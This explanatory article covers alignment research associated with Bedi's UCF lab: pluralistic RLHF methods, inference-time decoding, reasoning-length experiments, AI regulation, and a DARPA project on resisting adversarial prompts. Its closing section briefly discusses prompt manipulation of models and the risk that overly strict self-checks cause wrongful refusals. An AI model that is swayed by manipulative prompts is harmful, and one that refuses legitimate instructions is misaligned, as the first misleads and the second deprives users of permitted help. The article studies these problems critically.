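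The larger tests used Tulu2-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, and three pairs of groups:

- P1: answers for a primary-school pupil (A) or for a PhD student in the field (B)
- P2: concise answers (A) or very informative ones (B)
- P3: friendly, funny answers (A) or unfriendly ones (B)

GPT-4 simulated all the annotators. On P1, a single reward model's accuracy for the minority fell from 0.704 with equal groups to 0.488 at a ratio of 2:1, 0.452 at 6:1 and 0.42 at 10:1, the last three of which are worse than guessing. Its accuracy for the majority stayed near 0.72 at those three ratios. Expectation-maximization assigned every simulated user to the correct group after four iterations, but GPT-4 following two fixed instructions is much more consistent than two groups of real people.

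Chakraborty and colleagues then trained the language models and asked GPT-4 to compare their answers with those of the original Tulu2-7B on 50 prompts. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each trained model won, as judged for each group. The ratios are for models trained on a single reward, with group A as the majority.

| Training | P1A | P1B | P2A | P2B | P3A | P3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
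| MaxMin | 57.50 | 60.00 | 54.50 | 56.00 | 57.78 | 55.56 |
| Single, 1:1 | 56.00 | 51.97 | 53.73 | 54.00 | 55.85 | 52.62 |
| Single, 2:1 | 57.78 | 44.00 | 55.55 | 51.72 | 55.56 | 48.89 |
| Single, 6:1 | 54.81 | 48.00 | 52.14 | 49.40 | 58.06 | 46.67 |
| Single, 10:1 | 55.11 | 45.08 | 53.96 | 45.98 | 56.00 | 45.00 |

On P3, MaxMin scored about 9 points higher for the minority than the single reward at 6:1, with almost no loss for the majority. This comparison probably overstates MaxMin's advantage because, by the paper's description, its reward models came from 60 users split evenly between the groups, while the 6:1 model learned from skewed data. The 1:1 row is the fairer baseline. MaxMin beats it in all six columns, but by less than 3 points in five of them.

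With 50 prompts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 7 points, so most of these differences could be due to chance, but their consistent direction suggests a small real advantage. GPT-4 was both annotator and judge, so the results show how well the models fit GPT-4's portrayal of each group. Real members might judge differently.

### Later criticism and alternatives

*Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) supports the diagnosis. With standard RLHF, the model agreed with the judgments of the best-served group, the majority, 56.2% of the time and with those of the worst-served groups about 40% of the time. Learning separate rewards for clusters of preferences cut the gap from 15.9 points to 9.6 and raised accuracy for every group. The reported gains imply that the majority, at 63.5%, now trails one of the minority groups, at 73.1%.

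In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) call MaxMin the state of the art but find that its separate rewards work poorly for the small minorities it should protect. They reran the film-review test with different minority shares and found that MaxMin needed a share of about 20%, as in the original test, to approach parity between the groups.

The reason is that MaxMin fits each group's reward model only to that group's choices, and the error bound shrinks with the square root of the number of choices. If a minority supplies 100 of 10,000 comparisons, its error bound is about ten times what it would be with all the data. Mukherjee and colleagues therefore split the reward model into a shared layer trained on everyone's choices and a small set of weights for each group.

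In their film-review test, with a 1% minority, this raised the minority's average score from 0.590 to 0.687. Training on the true rewards gave 0.808. However, they had redesigned the groups so that both liked brevity, which is the kind of shared taste their method exploits. On school mathematics problems, their method scored higher than MaxMin with minorities of 1%, 5% and 10%, but MaxMin scored higher at 15% (0.317 against 0.277) and 20%. MaxMin also did better with a 1% minority than with a 5% one, so the results are probably noisier than the small quoted errors suggest. The criticism is convincing for very small minorities but much less so for a 20% minority.

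Another objection is that MaxMin optimizes for only one group at a time. Raising the worst-off group's reward from 1.0 to 1.1 would count as an improvement even if another group's fell from 9 to 2. *APPA* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2026) instead gives every group some weight in every update, and more to groups that have done badly so far. FedBC weighted devices in a similar way. On survey questions, APPA improved the worst-served group's alignment by up to 28% compared with plain averaging, and it usually had better overall alignment than training on the minimum. The models were small (0.6 to 3 billion parameters), and the groups' preferences were another model's predictions.

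Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, question whether a single compromise is needed. Suppose two equally large groups prefer different answers, and each values its preferred answer at 1 and the other at 0. Any model that treats everyone alike averages a value of 1/2, whatever mixture of answers it gives. A model given each user's group can average 1. Chatbots with user accounts often have such information, from custom instructions or memory of earlier conversations.

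Their algorithm, GLHF, learns from one comparison per user and handles overlapping groups. It guarantees that the members of each group would not, on average, much prefer any fixed mixture of answers to what they receive. Brodkey and colleagues consider this stronger than a guarantee for the worst-off group alone, because it compares each group's result with the best that group could achieve. In a test on people's ratings of four coffees, they divided the value of each group's best fixed mixture by the value the group received, so a ratio of 1 matches the best fixed mixture. For the worst-served group, this ratio averaged 1.08 with GLHF and 1.28 with a method that ignored groups.

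GLHF is the better approach when a service knows its users' groups and is allowed to use that knowledge. MaxMin is still useful when the service doesn't know the groups, or when everyone must see the same text, as with a public notice. MaxMin can also discover groups from people's choices, while GLHF needs developers to define them beforehand.

None of these methods includes a rule for which preferences deserve protection. *Position* (2026), a paper on aligning AI with people's aspirations, accepts the case against a single target but argues for a fixed minimum standard that would rule out many preferences people actually hold. MaxMin has no such standard. In the P3 test, it trained the model to satisfy the group that wanted unfriendly answers, and it would do the same for a group that wanted abusive ones.

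## The UCF lab: steering models as they write, and making them robust

PARL and MaxMin-RLHF train a model toward a goal. At UCF, Bedi has also worked on inference-time alignment, which steers a model's answers as it writes them and leaves the model itself unchanged. This suits developers who cannot afford to retrain billions of parameters, and it lets one model serve users with different goals.

Bedi divides generative AI development into pre-training, post-training and deployment, and says the SafeRR AI Lab works on the last two. The lab studies language models, models that also handle images, and systems that control robots. It also studies how attackers get past models' safeguards. Bedi's news page lists eleven papers accepted in 2026, including four at the machine-learning conference ICML, but most entries don't have titles yet.

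### Transfer Q*: judging a word by the answer it leads to

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A developer can steer it by raising the probability of tokens that lead to good answers. But reward models score finished answers, and steering has to happen before the answer is finished.

Chakraborty, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *Transfer Q Star*, state the goal for each token as

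maximize over π: average of Q*(s, z) − α · KL(π, π₀)

Here s is the prompt plus the text so far, and z is the next token. Q*(s, z) is the reward the finished answer would earn if the model wrote z and then continued as well as possible. The number α sets the strength of the KL penalty. The solution gives each token a probability proportional to π₀(z | s) · exp(Q*(s, z)/α), which is the RLHF formula applied to one token instead of a whole answer.

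Nobody can compute Q* exactly, because that requires knowing the best possible continuation. An earlier method, controlled decoding, estimates it by having the unaligned reference model finish the answer and measuring the resulting reward. Transfer Q* instead uses an already aligned model to finish the answer, since many are free to download.

The choice of model can change which token scores highest. Suppose token A leads to a plain answer that always gets a reward of 0.6, and token B starts a harder explanation that gets 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. The reference model succeeds 40% of the time, so controlled decoding scores B at 0.4, below A. The aligned model succeeds 90% of the time, so Transfer Q* scores B at 0.9, above A.

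The algorithm works as follows:

1. Take ten likely next tokens from the aligned model.
2. For each one, have the aligned model write a draft of the rest of the answer.
3. Score each completed draft with the reward model.
4. Multiply each token's probability under the aligned model by exp(score/α), and draw the next token from the result.
5. Discard the drafts and repeat until the answer is complete.

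When the available model was aligned to a different reward, Chakraborty and colleagues weight each draft by exp((r − r′)/β), up to a constant, where r is the reward they want, r′ is the one the model learned and β is the KL strength used in its training. With β = 1, a draft with r = 2 and r′ = 1 gets a weight of about 2.7. Either way, they estimate each token's value, which is an average, from a single draft, so the estimate is rough.

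Most of the tests used models with about seven billion parameters. GPT-4 compared answers to 300 prompts in each of three settings. Transfer Q* won or tied 65% to 67% of the time against controlled decoding, and 70% to 77% of the time against the aligned model writing normally. Because ties count in its favour, a method no better than its rival would score above 50%. The tests used only an approximate version of controlled decoding because its code was not available.

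Average reward was up to 1.45 times that of controlled decoding. This is weaker evidence than GPT-4's judgments, because the method searches for text that the reward model scores highly. One of the paper's own examples shows the difference between a high score and a correct answer. Asked to continue the sequence 2, 6, 14, 30, 62, Transfer Q* said that each term is three times the one before. (The next term is 126, since each term is double the last plus 2.)

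Chakraborty and colleagues also proved that the expected reward falls short of the maximum by at most β · KL(ρ*, ρ₀) minus a term that depends on how far the steering moves the aligned model, where ρ* always writes the best answer and ρ₀ is the reference model. This bound can be large for long answers. If the reference model gives each token of a 100-token best answer a probability of 50%, the KL term is 69, and with β = 0.1 the bound is 6.9 before the subtraction. A bound that large is uninformative if rewards run from 0 to 1. The proof also uses exact averages rather than single drafts.

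The main practical problem is computing time. For a 200-token answer, the algorithm as written generates ten drafts of up to 199 tokens at the first step, ten of up to 198 at the second, and so on. The total is about 199,000 draft tokens, or roughly a thousand for every token kept. Writing the drafts in parallel shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total work. Other methods need much less computing time. *ALIGNBEAM* (2026), another group's system for making answers safer as a model writes, took 4.9 to 6.5 times as long as the unsteered model. Chakraborty and colleagues call decoding "cost-effective" because it avoids training. That is plausible for a few answers, but a service that writes millions would probably do better to retrain the model once.

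### Satisficing: one goal and a threshold

Transfer Q* pursues one reward, but developers usually want several things at once. A common solution is to add the rewards together with weights, which are hard to choose. El Hajj Chehade, Ghosal and colleagues (2025), in *Bounded Rationality for LLMs*, instead borrow Herbert Simon's idea of satisficing: people often pursue one main goal and only need the others to be good enough. With helpfulness as the main goal and safety as the other, the problem for each token is

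maximize over π: average of Q₁(s, z) − α · KL(π, π₀)

subject to: average of Q₂(s, z) ≥ c

Q₁ and Q₂ are the expected helpfulness and safety of the finished answer, and c is the threshold. To choose c, they had a model answer test prompts and asked GPT-4 which answers were harmless. The safety scores ran from −36 to 0, and GPT-4 rated over 90% of the answers scoring −12 or higher as harmless.

Three possible answers to a risky question show what a threshold does:

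| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| A: full answer with dangerous details | 9 | −20 |
| B: useful answer without them | 7 | −10 |
| C: refusal | 2 | −2 |

Maximizing helpfulness alone selects A. Adding the two scores gives −11 for A, −3 for B and 0 for C, which selects C. Requiring a safety score of at least −12 rules out A, and B is the more helpful of the remaining two. A weighted sum can also select B if the weight on safety is between 0.2 and 0.625, but that range changes from prompt to prompt.

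However, the method, called SITAlign, applies the threshold to an average, not to each answer. It uses a multiplier λ, the same kind of price as in Bedi's Kanpur papers, and makes each option's probability proportional to

π₀ · exp((Q₁ + λ · Q₂)/α)

If the three answers start out equally likely and α = 1, a multiplier of about 0.31 brings the average safety score to −12. The model then writes B 70% of the time, but it still writes the dangerous answer A 24% of the time, because the safer answers offset it in the average. Bedi's work on zero constraint violation had the same limitation. This hardly matters for a preference such as humor, but for safety a rule that rejects individual answers would be better.

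Finding λ exactly would take a repeated search at every token, so El Hajj Chehade and colleagues use a one-step formula. The published formula appears to be wrong. With α = 1 and one constraint, it should divide the shortfall in average safety by the variance of the safety scores, but it divides by the average of their squares because the derivation replaces a logarithm with the quantity inside it. Suppose the scores average −14, with a standard deviation of 3, and the threshold is −12. λ should be 2/9, or 0.22, but the formula gives 2/205, or 0.01, which would raise the average by less than 0.1 instead of 2.

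The theory does not rule out such an error. The paper's bound on the harm from a poor λ assumes the worst possible estimate, so it does not shrink as the estimate improves. The bound also applies to the goal and the constraint combined, and does not guarantee that the model meets the threshold.

The experiments compared SITAlign with MOD, a leading method that uses weighted sums, on three pairs of goals. When the goal was helpfulness with a limit on harm, SITAlign's rate of wins and ties on helpfulness was 22.3% higher than MOD's, as judged by GPT-4. For helpfulness with a minimum of humor, the improvement was about 10%. MOD did better on the secondary goals, as expected, because it keeps maximizing them. A different weighting would have moved MOD toward helpfulness, so the results are better evidence that SITAlign strikes a reasonable balance than that thresholds work better than weights.

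El Hajj Chehade and colleagues counted the secondary goal as met if SITAlign won or tied half of GPT-4's comparisons on it. That criterion does not test whether the average safety score reached −12, so the results do not show whether the formula for λ worked.

SITAlign estimates Q₁ and Q₂ the way Transfer Q* does, with separate drafts for each reward. With two goals and ten candidate tokens, it therefore needs 20 drafts for each token it generates, about twice the work of Transfer Q*. The paper does not report running times.

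### When more reasoning lowers accuracy

A model can also use more computing time on an answer by reasoning for longer. Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, and by 2025 several groups had reported that making this working longer improved accuracy. Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Does Thinking More always Help?*, tested how far the improvement goes. Whenever a model produced the marker that ends its reasoning, they replaced it with the word "Wait" so that the model continued. They did this with three open models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, all trained to imitate the larger DeepSeek-R1, on three sets of mathematics problems.

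On school-level problems, the smallest model normally used 385 tokens of reasoning and got 82.2% right. Accuracy rose to 87.3% at about 1,100 tokens and then fell to 70.3% at nearly 16,000. On a harder set, accuracy rose from 83.2% to 84.7%, then fell to 78.3% at a similar length. The other models also improved at first and then declined.

Ghosal and colleagues explain this with two bell curves, one for the model's answers and one for the reward. Suppose the answers centre on a point 2 units from the best one, and the reward curve has a width of 0.5. If the answers also have a spread of 0.5, they almost never land near the best one, and the average reward is 0.01. The average peaks at 0.12 when the spread is about 1.9, because more answers land near the best one by chance. At a spread of 5, most answers are too far away, and the average falls to 0.07. On this account the early gain is an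 "illusion", because the answers still centre on the same point.

Longer reasoning did make the answers more varied. On the school problems, their entropy (a measure of how much the final answer changes between attempts) rose from 0.23 to 2.79 as reasoning grew from 385 to 6,136 tokens. This fits the explanation but does not prove it, because repeated interruptions could cause both the variety and the later errors. The bell curve is also a poor model of arithmetic. If a model is confident that the answer is 17 and the correct answer is 42, making it more random will rarely produce 42. So some of the early gain probably came from the model correcting its mistakes. Whatever the cause, five more points of accuracy means about 67 more correct answers on the 1,320 test problems.

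They recommend instead using the same number of tokens for several independent attempts and taking the most common answer. With a budget of 16,000 tokens, this raised the smallest model's accuracy on school problems by 10.1 points over normal reasoning, while repeated "Wait" prompts lowered it by 11.8. Majority voting was already familiar, so the useful contribution is the comparison at an equal token budget.

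Voting works only if the right answer is the most common one. If each attempt is right 60% of the time and all the wrong attempts agree, a vote among 41 attempts, about as many as 16,000 tokens would allow here, is right about 90% of the time. If each attempt is right only 40% of the time, the vote is right about 10% of the time.

Ghosal and colleagues forced small models to continue after they had finished reasoning, which is very different from turning reasoning on in a larger model. Their results therefore do not show that reasoning in general is useless, or that models trained to reason at length get worse. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) tested larger models on factual questions and found that turning reasoning on raised GPT-5's accuracy from 20.1% to 41.4% on one test and from 14.6% to 64.9% on another.

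### Regulation and biosecurity

Bedi has also co-written papers on policy. *Auction-Based Regulation for Artificial Intelligence* (Bornstein, Che and colleagues, 2024) proposes that a regulator set a minimum safety score, admit every model that reaches it, and pair the admitted models at random. The company with the safer model in each pair earns a bonus, such as a tax credit. This is an "all-pay" auction because companies pay for safety work whether or not they win.

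Suppose reaching the minimum costs 0.5, and companies are equally likely to value the bonus at anything from 0 to 0.5. A company that values it at 0.3 should then spend 0.59. It may take part even if releasing its model is worth only 0.48, because its 60% chance of winning the bonus makes up the difference. In simulations with invented valuations, the auction raised compliance by 20% and participation by up to 15% compared with a minimum standard alone. The theory assumes that one score measures safety and that more spending reliably raises it. The scheme would fail if a company could raise its score without making its model safer.

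The biosecurity work concerns the misuse of generative AI in biology. Bedi's site lists a 2025 paper in *Nature Biotechnology* and his role in organizing the first workshop on biosecurity safeguards for generative AI at the NeurIPS conference. dblp also lists *Generative AI for Biosciences: Emerging Threats and Roadmap to Biosecurity*, an October 2025 preprint by Zaixi Zhang, Bedi and others, including the geneticist George Church. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents' biological skills, lists watermarking, removing dangerous knowledge from models and stricter screening of synthetic DNA orders among the safeguards in this field.

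### The DARPA project

In *UCF Researcher Aims to Make AI Safer, More Reliable* (August 2026), the university announced a one-year, $340,000 grant to Bedi from DARPA, the US military's research agency. The project is about "self-hardening", in which a model would detect misleading instructions, tricky wording or hostile input and strengthen its own answers in response. Possible uses include defence operations, autonomous systems and robotics.

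Bedi argues that models are becoming more capable but remain easy to manipulate with carefully written prompts. He told UCF that the field needs to go beyond "surface-level alignment" to systems that can "recognize, withstand, and recover from adversarial pressure". He believes that fixed safety rules and outside corrections are not enough on their own, and that even a small deviation can have serious consequences in critical work.

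The concern is reasonable, but the announcement gives only aims, with no method, test or results. The hard part will be deciding what a model should rely on when it checks its own reasoning, since a prompt that distorts the reasoning may also distort the check. Too strict a check would also make the model refuse legitimate instructions, so a convincing test would have to measure both missed attacks and wrongful refusals, using attacks the model did not see in training.
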